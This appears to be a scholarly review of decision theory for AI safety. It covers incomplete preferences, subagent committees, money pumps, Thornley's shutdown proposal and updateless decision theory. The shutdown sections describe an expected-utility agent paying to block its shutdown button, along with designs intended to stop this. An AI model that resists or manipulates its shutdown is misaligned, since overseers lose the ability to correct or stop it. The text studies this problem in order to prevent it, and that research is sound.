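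This finding is compatible with the low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues report, because the two groups tested for different properties. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. Its preferences contain no cycle, because it still chooses A over C more often than not. But if it had a single ranking with independent noise, it should choose A over C at least 90% of the time. Chawla and colleagues' test detects that shortfall, which a count of cycles would miss. Their models were also small, with at most 35 billion parameters.

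Following de Finetti, Andrews and Sarkar tested whether models' beliefs were coherent. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return on the next day would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. A computer then searched for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. The coin with credences of 0.6 and 0.7 scores 0.15 on this measure. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 0.002 on average, the best result in a group that included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while Mistral Small 3.2 scored about 0.2, worse than the coin. GPT-OSS-120B's errors were mostly not random, since it gave identical answers 95% of the time when asked again. It became much less coherent when the user remarked that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Its incoherence almost vanished when the researchers asked all 14 questions at once. This suggests the model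 could reason coherently about related events when it saw them together, and it fits the view that coherence takes computation.

None of this settles the dispute over completeness. Mazeika and colleagues use "completeness" for how decisively and consistently a model picks one option, but the axiom allows indifference, so an agent indifferent between all things would satisfy it. A model that must answer "A" or "B" also has no way to leave a pair unranked. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) has a better design, because it counts an answer such as "incomparable" as a violation, but a model might also give that answer when the options are tied. The usual test is to improve one option slightly, which breaks a tie but may leave an unranked pair unranked. Ajayi and colleagues' seven-step ladders improve options in this way, but their score treats a stretch of unchanged choices as a pass, even though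 an unranked pair would be expected to produce that pattern.

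## Incomplete preferences and committees of subagents

The coherence argument depends on the completeness axiom, and economists have studied decision theory without that axiom since 1962. They found that a set of utility functions can represent many incomplete preferences that a single one cannot. In 2019, AI safety writers reached a similar idea by picturing an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. The topic became practical when Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown.

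### Ties and unranked pairs

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or have no ranking of them, and slightly improving one option helps to show which. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, gives the example of someone who has no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown at certain salaries. If they were indifferent, adding one dollar to the accountant's salary would make them prefer accounting. Most people would still have no preference, so they do not rank the two careers.

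The test relies on transitivity. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A and B, and let A⁺ be a slightly improved version of A. The agent strictly prefers A⁺ to A, so it must also strictly prefer A⁺ to B. If it has no preference between A⁺ and B, it is not indifferent between A and B. Thornley calls an unranked pair a "preferential gap".

### Several utilities in place of one

The game theorist Robert Aumann published "Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom" in 1962. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard for rational people. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if the odds are reversed, yet be unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would switch. The usual way of measuring utility, as in the example of the three holidays, requires her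 to name them.

Aumann proved that a person with incomplete preferences still has a utility function u such that if she strictly prefers x to y, then u(x) is greater than u(y). A higher number does not imply a preference, because u also assigns numbers to options she has not ranked against each other.

A set of utility functions removes this defect. For a set U, the rule is

y ≼ x if and only if u(y) ≤ u(x) for every u in U.

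x is at least as good as y exactly when every utility in the set scores x at least as high as y. With two utilities, each option can be written as a pair of scores: A = (2, 0), A⁻ = (1, 0) and B = (0, 2). The agent prefers A to A⁻, because A is better on the first score and no worse on the second. It does not rank A against B, or A⁻ against B, because the two utilities order each pair in opposite ways.

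In 2002, Efe Ok gave conditions for this kind of representation for options without probabilities. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok extended it to lotteries in 2004. For a finite number of basic outcomes, Danan (2022) states in *Partial Utilitarianism* that a set of expected utility functions represents an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences are transitive, independent and continuous, and rank every option as at least as good as itself. Completeness is the only von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom missing. Danan also credits "Multiperson Utility", a 1998 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells. Groups were also one of the reasons Dubra and his co-authors studied incomplete preferences, since a coalition needs a separate utility function for each member.

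Truman Bewley applied the same idea to beliefs in 1986. His agent has a set of probability distributions, or priors, and prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior. Economists now call this the "Bewley unanimity rule" (e.g. Faro and Lefort 2019, *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*). Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent keeps what it has unless every prior favours a change. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if a new firm survives the year, and a person's priors for survival run from 30% to 60%. Its expected value to her then runs from $3 to $6. She will buy it for less than $3, sell it for more than $6, and do neither at prices in between. The Dutch book argument requires a single price at which she would both buy and sell.

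Economists had also applied the unanimity rule to one person's conflicting selves. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, describes a growing practice of treating someone who chooses inconsistently as a set of agents, such as one for each date at which she might decide. She counts as preferring x to y only if every agent does.

### Wentworth's committee

In a 2019 forum post called "Why Subagents?", AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagined an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushroom to a plain one, and likes both toppings together best. It will not trade either topping for the other, because it would rather keep whichever it has. Its preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can take its money through a circular series of trades.

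Wentworth represented this agent as a committee of two members, one who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushroom. Their scores are (0, 0) for the plain pizza, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both. Either member can veto a trade, so the committee accepts one only if it lowers neither score. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided the preferences have no cycles.

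The number of members in the smallest committee that can represent a set of incomplete preferences is called the order dimension. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller defined it in 1941 as the smallest number of complete rankings such that one item is preferred to another exactly when every ranking places it higher. The four pizzas need two rankings. Adding a third topping on the same pattern makes eight pizzas, which need a committee of three.

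| In "Why Subagents?" | Earlier work | How closely they match |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak utility", which is higher whenever there is a preference but not only then | Aumann, 1962 | Same idea, new name |
| A committee that must agree unanimously | Ok, 2002; Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004 | Same formula, for finitely many options without probabilities |
| The smallest possible committee | Dushnik and Miller, 1941 | Wentworth uses the standard term |
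| An agent with no preference keeps what it has | Bewley, 1986 | Same rule, though Bewley's disagreements are between beliefs |
| Preferences that depend on the path taken, explained by a hidden state | None of these papers | Wentworth's addition |

At least the first row is a rediscovery. Wentworth wrote that he chose the term "weak utility" because it seemed natural and he did not know of a standard one. Economists call such a function a Richter–Peleg utility, after papers from 1966 and 1970.

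Wentworth also ended with a conjecture that a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers could represent any inexploitable agent once uncertainty was added, and called this "a wide-open problem". Much of the answer already existed. Dubra and his co-authors had covered lotteries, and Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni had published a theory in 2013 in which both probabilities and utilities can vary across the set. However, these economists assumed independence, and their theorems don't derive the committee from the agent's inexploitability, as Wentworth hoped to do.

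Wentworth's treatment of path dependence has no counterpart in the papers above. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston when she has come from Washington, and Boston to New York when she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. She can never swap one for the other, so she has no preference between them, and the remaining preferences no longer conflict. Other fields commonly add a variable to record the past. Wentworth's contribution was to connect this method with incomplete preferences and apply the result to markets and minds.

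### Markets without a utility function

Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Traders do not give their wealth to one another, so a market has no preference between two distributions of wealth, but its later trades depend on how wealth is distributed. He said that economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent.

A reader replied that Wentworth's version was an original result. The reader and Ryan Kidd, another member of the forum, had searched the economics literature and found one paper proving that a market's utility function could not have a certain restricted form. They had found no paper showing that a market might have no utility function at all, and a bounty had not produced one either.

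The search missed well-known work. In 1953 W. M. Gorman worked out when a group of consumers behaves like a single consumer however the group's income is divided. This happens only if all of them, rich or poor, would spend an extra dollar in the same way. If Ann buys only apples and Ben buys only bread, what they buy with $12 between them depends on how they divide it.

| | Apple price | Bread price | Ann's money | Ben's money | They buy |
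|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | $1 | $2 | $2 | $10 | 2 apples, 5 loaves |
| Second week | $2 | $1 | $10 | $2 | 5 apples, 2 loaves |

In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $9, so a single shopper who made both purchases must have preferred the first basket in the first week and the second basket in the second. No utility function that values both goods can explain both purchases. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu went further and showed that the rationality of individual consumers places almost no restriction on how a market's total demand responds to prices.

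The one paper the search found sounds like "The Non-Existence of Representative Agents" by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv. They find that a representative agent can rarely have a utility function of the same type as the people it represents. The reader later concluded that economists use "representative agent" only in this narrow sense, but Gorman asked the broader question. Wentworth may well have been the first to describe a market as an inexploitable agent with incomplete preferences, but others had already found that a market can lack a utility function.

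### A money pump for completeness

The committee avoids some bad trades by keeping what it has, but an agent that chooses freely between unranked options is more likely to make them. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the standard example in 1997, and Gustafsson's book on money pumps develops it.

Take the options A = (2, 0), A⁻ = (1, 0) and B = (0, 2). The agent starts with A and learns that it will be able to swap A for B, and then B for A⁻. It may accept both swaps, because it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A⁻. It then has A⁻ when it could have kept A, which it strictly prefers.

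This pump is weaker than the ones for cyclic preferences, because nothing forces the agent to make either swap. The agent can avoid it by following Thornley's rule, which is never to take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent swaps A for B, it has turned down A, so it refuses to swap B for A⁻, which is worse than A. It had no preference for A⁻ over B, so by its own standards it loses nothing by refusing.

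Thornley also argued that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose the rule excluded A⁻ at the second step, and the only other option, C, was even worse. Then both options at the second step would be worse than A. An agent with foresight would foresee this and keep A at the start.

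Philosophers had already defended incomplete preferences against the charge of irrationality. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argued for revising decision theory so that it would guide such agents. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, used a sequence of choices between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over time. Thornley's contribution was to use this possibility against a claim about how advanced AI must behave.

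### The case for completing preferences

In 2023 Wentworth changed his mind. Nate Soares of MIRI had persuaded him that the members of a committee would make agreements with one another, and that these agreements would complete its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument with another pizza, which John and David must share:

| Utility | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
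|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. John could promise to give up his veto in return for David promising to give up his. Whether both gain depends on how often each trade comes up, so Wentworth and Lorell randomize whether each promise takes effect.

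Suppose the pair will hold mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy 80% of the time. If they hold mushroom, they will be offered anchovy for it, and if they hold anchovy, they will be offered pepperoni. With the vetoes in place, David's expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6, and John's is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. If both give up their vetoes completely, David's falls to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so he will not agree. Now suppose John gives up his veto completely, but David's promise to give up his takes effect only a quarter of the time. The pair will end up with anchovy 80% of the time, the same as with the vetoes, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20%. David's expected utility is then 2.8 and John's is 1.4, so both do better than with the vetoes.

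Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" when the agent prefers one option to another but doesn't rank either against a third. They argue that an agreement of this kind can always improve on strongly incomplete preferences, and that all other preferences can be described by a utility function. The second claim restates a textbook result in new terms. Transitive preferences are strongly incomplete exactly when they violate a condition called negative transitivity, and economists have long known that a strict preference meeting that condition has a utility function when there are finitely many options. Strong incompleteness is also what the small-improvement test checks for.

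Their main conclusion also has precedents. Their subtitle for economists is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". In 1982, George Constantinides showed that when people can trade claims on every possible future event, market prices behave as if one composite consumer had set them. That consumer's preferences depend on the initial distribution of wealth, which is why his result is compatible with Gorman's. Wentworth's two posts therefore follow two lines of work that economists had already reconciled. But using the second line of work to predict that an AI would modify its own preferences seems to be new.

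Wentworth and Lorell point out several limits of the argument. John and David must have the same beliefs about which offers are coming, and they must ignore the future while trading, although they think about it when they sign. A commenter added that some choices cannot be undone. If John and David are dying on an island and a rescue boat can take only one of them, neither will agree to the other's rescue, because no later trade could make up for it.

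### The Caprice Rule

Thornley replied in the comments that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way to act on incomplete preferences, in which a member vetoes any trade that would immediately make it worse off. Suppose an agent holds A = (2, 0) and can swap it for B = (0, 2), and then B for A⁺ = (3, 0). The first member vetoes the first swap, so the agent keeps A and misses A⁺. Bewley's inertia would have the same effect if the agent considered only the next trade.

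Thornley's alternative was the Caprice Rule, named after a rule the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions. The agent looks at whole sequences of trades. It rules out any sequence whose result is worse than another available sequence's on some utility and better on none, and picks freely among the rest. In the example, the sequences end in A, B and A⁺. A is worse than A⁺, so the agent makes the first swap and then either keeps B or swaps it for A⁺, which avoids the dominated strategy without ranking B against A⁺.

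If an agent can foresee the trades, it can use the Caprice Rule and gains nothing by completing its preferences. If it can't, it will sometimes miss A⁺, but it won't know that, so it has no reason to change. The argument for agreements still works if something else, such as a designer or a training process, plans ahead for the agent. Thornley accepted this but pointed out that it differs from the original claim that capable agents would make themselves coherent.

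Even a designer may have nothing to gain from making the agent always choose A or always choose B. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of two situations. In the first, choosing A means missing A⁺, and in the second, choosing B means missing an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a dominated result is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. A designer can reduce this chance only by knowing that one situation is more likely than the other.

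### Petersen's theorem

Petersen turned this reply into proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen, who had studied philosophy and economics, calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proofs start from Strong Maximality, a choice rule that the philosopher Richard Bradley had proposed for incomplete preferences in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent following this rule eliminates every option that is worse than another, then any option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies the rule to plans and also excludes any plan that was worse than another at an earlier point. In the pump for completeness, this excludes A⁻ even after the agent has given up A.

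The agent's preferences need not be complete or even transitive. They must satisfy Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of options, each at least as good as the last, that contains a strict preference. Petersen also assumes that the preferences do not change, that the tree of choices is finite and that the agent has precise probabilities. The results then depend on how the agent plans:

- A naive chooser, which picks the best plan afresh at every step, is invulnerable if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
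- A sophisticated chooser, which predicts its later choices, is invulnerable even without that condition. Petersen shows that Bradley's original rule would not be enough here.
- A resolute chooser is invulnerable almost by definition, since it never departs from a plan that was acceptable at the start.

Petersen's argument answers Wentworth and Lorell's claim that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximizing utility. It extends earlier work, including papers by Hammond, McClennen and Rabinowicz, which Petersen cites throughout. Petersen now lists "Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom" as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

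### Shutdown

Wentworth returned to the subject because Thornley had entered a contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem. The problem is to design a useful agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button. Thornley shows why completeness makes this hard. Suppose the agent prefers a long life in which it makes $2 to a long life in which it makes $1. A third possibility is a short life that ends when someone presses the button early. If the agent is indifferent between the short life and the $1 life, it must prefer the $2 life to the short one. If it is indifferent between the short life and the $2 life, it must prefer the short life to the $1 one. Either way, it will sometimes have a reason to interfere with the button.

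Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between lives of the same length. For lotteries, Thornley adds a principle called Timestep Dominance. The agent must prefer one lottery to another if it gives at least as much expected utility for every possible time of shutdown, and more for at least one. In the following example, blocking the button costs the agent $1 but makes an early shutdown much less likely:

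| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $1, with probability 0.9 | $3, with probability 0.1 | $1.20 |
| Block the button | $0, with probability 0.1 | $2, with probability 0.9 | $1.80 |

An agent that maximizes its expected total will block the button. An agent that follows Timestep Dominance will not, because not blocking leaves it $1 better off whether shutdown comes early or late. This agent does not count a longer life as a gain, so it will not pay for one. To train such an agent, Thornley suggests giving it less reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, so that it learns to vary between lengths.

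The proposal fails if the agent's choices gradually fill in the missing preferences, which Petersen calls trammelling. Petersen argues that this does not happen when the agent knows its decision tree, because the set of plans it may choose from at the start never shrinks. Some trammelling can occur when the tree turns out to be larger than the agent thought, but Petersen proves a limit on it. If the options fall into classes, and two options are comparable exactly when they belong to the same class, the agent may still choose from at least one option in each class.

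That condition is demanding. The pizza committee does not meet it, because sausage is comparable with both pepperoni and anchovy, which are not comparable with each other. Thornley's lives do meet it, since each length forms its own class. But lotteries over those lives might not meet it, and the proof also does not cover chance events.

Wentworth objected that the limit doesn't help once an agent has picked a plan, because the agent will then act as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. If the plan involves manipulating the button, the fact that the agent could have picked another doesn't make it safe. Petersen replied that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again, and that Thornley's other principles, such as Timestep Dominance, are what stop it from manipulating the button. But Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that followed all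 of these principles together would behave. The theorem shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose competently, but it leaves open whether the proposal would keep an agent from resisting shutdown.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use incompleteness for a different purpose. They study a machine that has to learn a person's preferences and can act, do nothing or defer to her. Companies commonly train language models by requiring people to pick the better of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who must choose between options she cannot compare will look error-prone to the machine, because she may reverse her choice the next time. The machine then has less reason to let her overrule it.

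Their remedy is to let her keep both options and to have the machine learn several utilities instead of one. In one example, a person's two utilities are 9.47 and 3.05 for one option and 7.25 and 1.79 for a second. The second is lower on both, so she rejects it. A third option scores 9.1 and 8.88, which is lower than the first on one utility but higher on the other, so she keeps both. This is the multi-utility formula again, except that a machine now estimates the utilities from data.

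For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity instead. They rank obedience to a shutdown instruction above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. They acknowledge that such a ranking would be hard for a machine to learn from people's choices. Absolute priorities also have a familiar drawback in decision theory, since an agent with one will sacrifice any amount of success at its task to reduce the chance of disobedience even slightly.

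## Updateless decision theory and resolute choice

People often make a plan and later find they would rather do something else. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a rational agent should then keep to its plan. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything, even if it never adopted that policy. This is now called updateless decision theory (UDT). The philosopher Christopher Meacham was working on a very similar theory at about the same time, and apparently neither knew of the other.

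### Plans that stop looking best

The economist Robert Strotz published the first formal treatment of the problem in 1955–56. Suppose a man values money due in t days at the sum divided by 1 + t. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, he picks the $110, because 110/32 is about 3.4 and 100/31 is about 3.2. When day 30 arrives, $100 today is worth 100 to him and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so he takes the $100, even though he has learned nothing new. A man who discounted by a constant 1% a day would not reverse his choice, because each day's delay would reduce the reward's value by the same fraction. Strotz saw two remedies for people who don't discount at a constant rate. They can bind themselves in advance, or they can use sophisticated choice, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow.

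In 1976 Peter Hammond discussed a person who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but would not want to stop after trying it. A naive chooser tries the drug and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated chooser abstains. The example has the same structure as the story of Ulysses and the Sirens.

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Three of McClennen's conditions show what each way of choosing gives up:

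- Normal-form coincidence: the agent ranks the plans in a decision tree as it would if it had to pick one complete plan from a table, once and for all.
- Dynamic consistency: a plan that is best at the start is still best at each later choice point it leads to.
- Separability: at each choice point, the agent chooses as if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.

An agent whose preferences violate the independence axiom must sometimes give up at least one of three conditions. A naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency, a sophisticated chooser gives up normal-form coincidence, and a resolute chooser gives up separability. McClennen defended resolute choice on the practical ground that a sophisticated agent uses resources to constrain its later choices, while a resolute agent can follow its plan without those constraints.

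### Doing what you would have bound yourself to do

Resolute choice requires an agent to have made a plan, but Meacham's theory does not. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) begins with a puzzle by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the next is a quarter, and so on. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to Eve, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, since one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything.

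Arntzenius and his co-authors blamed Eve's situation rather than her reasoning. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, doing so would be rational under standard decision theory. Meacham answered that this only shows she would be fine in a different situation, and that a rule that leads her to disaster in her actual situation is still at fault if another rule would avoid it.

To show that such rules exist, Meacham described "cohesive decision theory". A comprehensive strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. Its value is

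CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w, and ic(w : s) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows s. Reading that supposition as ordinary conditional probability gives an evidential version of the theory, and there is a causal version too. The agent finds a strategy with the highest value and performs the act it prescribes for her present problem. For Eve, this makes it permissible to stop after some finite number of pieces. In Meacham's words, the rule advises her to choose "the acts that she would have wanted to bind herself to".

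In footnote 34 of the paper, Meacham adds that the agent needs no willpower or earlier plan. She also doesn't ignore what she has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of belief. One might object that she should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current credences, the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove.

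The initial credences are harder to specify. A person's first beliefs seem an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers "ur-priors", the credences the person ought to have if she had no evidence. The footnote also sketches a global version, in which a single strategy covers every possible agent and each agent carries out its part of it.

Meacham did not claim that cohesive decision theory was correct, and pointed out some awkward results. Consider an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. The strategy "go and don't drink" has the highest value, so under the theory she should go, even though she expects to drink. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home.

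### Counterfactual mugging

Writers on the forum reached a similar idea through a different puzzle. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) imagines Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tossing a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100, and nothing else depends on your answer. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You learn all this after the coin has landed tails.

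Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs $100. Causal and evidential decision theory both start from the agent's current beliefs, which include the fact that the coin landed tails, so both refuse. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki page, points out that an agent following either theory would see the value of agreeing if someone asked it beforehand.

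In August 2009, Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described a decision algorithm that pays. The post treats the agent as a program S and the world as another program that runs S at certain points. The algorithm works as follows:

1. S starts with a list of programs that the world might be, probabilities for them, and a utility function over the ways they might run.
2. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data.
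3. For each possible output Y, S estimates how every program on the list would run if S returned Y on input X.
4. S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

An ordinary Bayesian agent that saw tails would drop the possibility of heads before step 3. S keeps it, because the program that describes heads contains a prediction of what S does on tails. In Dai's example, the agent starts with $100. If S returns "pay", the agent ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent ends with $100 either way, so paying is better by the same $4,950 on average.

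This result depends on how accurately Omega predicts. If Omega predicts correctly with probability r, whichever policy the agent has, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 50.5%.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In Dai's second example, balls are drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The agent watches the draws and, before each one, states the probability that the ball will be red. A standard scoring formula rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, so after one red ball the agent says 4/9, as an ordinary Bayesian would. Meacham's footnote makes the same point about strategies.

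The first version of UDT had a flaw, because it chose an output for one input at a time. Suppose that two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, and both win a prize if one answers A and the other answers B. Each copy can see that its best answer depends on the other's, but choosing its own answer separately gives it no way to settle which copy should say A. *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's correction, UDT1.1, to February 2010. The agent now chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then looks up the output for the input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this as

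EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where f is a mapping, E is a way the programs might run, U(E) is its utility and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f.

This is almost the same formula as Meacham's. The dates alone don't show that either author rediscovered the other's idea. A draft of Meacham's paper is dated 20 May 2009, three months before Dai's post, but the paper was not published in a journal until 2010. Dai had already sent what the *Timeline* lists as "a 2006 proto-UDT" to a mailing list. Dai described the 2009 post as a synthesis of ideas from the forum with a few of Dai's own, and cited no academic work on planning in it.

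### The absent-minded driver

A month later Dai did engage with academic work, in a forum post about a problem that the economists Piccione and Rubinstein had introduced in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he misses both he will spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

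If the driver must either always exit or always continue, he should continue, for a payoff of 1. But if he reaches an intersection and thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, exiting seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical, because he knew all along that he would reach an intersection and his preferences have not changed.

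The conflict remains if he can randomize. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, the plan is worth

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver who follows this plan always visits the first intersection and visits the second two thirds of the time. On reaching an intersection, he should therefore believe that it is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. He might then reconsider p by maximizing

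0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 gets only 1 on average, less than the 4/3 he would have had by following his plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied in the same year that there was no inconsistency. The driver at an intersection controls only what he does there, so he should hold fixed what he would do at the other one. Suppose he would continue there with probability 2/3. If he is at the first intersection and continues, he can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he is at the second and continues, he gets 1. He is at the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, so continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting is worth 0.4 × 4, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

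In a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai cited both papers and asked why their authors had not adopted a simpler answer. The driver could remember or recompute the plan that was best at the start and follow it, without asking where he is. UDT does this by exiting for one third of its random inputs. Dai also listed drawbacks of the test that Aumann and his co-authors used. A choice can pass it without being the best plan, and no choice passes if the driver can't randomize, because exiting looks better at each intersection if he always continues, and continuing looks better if he always exits.

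Dai guessed that the simple answer might have been too obvious to publish, or might have seemed too alien for humans, who do not choose their own decision procedures as an AI might. Piccione and Rubinstein had already stated its main principle: someone who has chosen an optimal strategy need not check it again unless his information or preferences change. They treated this principle as one side of the paradox. Dai added the claim that it should take precedence over the other side, in this problem and every similar one.

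### Where the theories part

Counterfactual mugging can be turned into a decision tree that distinguishes all the approaches. The agent hears of the offer before the coin toss and, at the first choice point, can pay $10 to sign a contract that forces it to pay on tails. Omega then makes its prediction, and the coin is tossed. If it lands tails and the agent has not signed, the agent chooses whether to pay. In the second column of the table, the first choice point is removed, so the agent hears of the offer only after seeing tails. In the third column, the coin is also replaced with the trillionth digit of pi. An odd digit counts as tails, and the agent has already worked out that the digit is odd.

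| | Hears of the offer before the toss | First hears of it after tails | First hears of it after calculating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to pay without a contract, then refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Sophisticated | Signs the contract, for an expected $4,940 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Resolute | Pays without a contract, for an expected $4,950 | Refuses, having made no plan | Refuses |
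| Cohesive | Pays without a contract | Pays | Refuses, if its initial credences include all mathematical truths |
| UDT | Pays without a contract | Pays | Pays only if it judges the policy as it looked before the calculation |

The second column shows the difference between a plan an agent has made and one it would have made. A resolute agent follows the plan it made earlier, but in this case it made none. Under cohesive decision theory and UDT, all that matters is which plan would have been best.

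The theories also differ over which beliefs an agent should use to judge a plan. Suppose the agent sees tails on Monday, hears of the offer on Tuesday and has to answer on Wednesday. A resolute agent that makes its plan on Tuesday will plan to refuse, and will keep to that plan. Cohesive decision theory and UDT instead judge plans by a prior that leaves out what the agent saw on Monday, and that prior may never have been anyone's actual opinion. Meacham allows in a footnote that different people might have different ur-priors, in which case two people with the same evidence and goals could be required to do different things.

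In the third column, the alternative outcome was never possible. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an initial credence function that obeys it rules out an even digit. Paying then costs $100 in every world the agent considers. UDT needs probabilities for mathematical statements the agent has not yet checked. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would supply them and called the general question an open problem, so the 2009 algorithm does not settle this case.

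A 2026 LessWrong post drew a similar distinction in more general terms. It separates three questions about any decision theory: how to score a gamble, what to suppose when considering an act, and how choices at different times should fit together. Within the third question, it distinguishes resoluteness, which concerns what an agent does when an earlier plan conflicts with a later preference, from updatelessness, which concerns the point of view from which the agent chooses a policy. An agent can have both, and the two may lead to the same behaviour in one decision tree but not in another.

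The same post shows that an updateless agent still needs an answer to the first question. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on tails and offers Z dollars on heads. An agent that values every dollar equally adopts a policy of paying if Z is above $100. For an agent that has $1,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth, Z must be above about $111. For an agent that follows one risk-averse rule proposed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which departs from expected utility, Z must be above $300. If Z is $250, the third agent refuses to pay and the other two pay, although all three are equally updateless.

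### The exchange over blind spots

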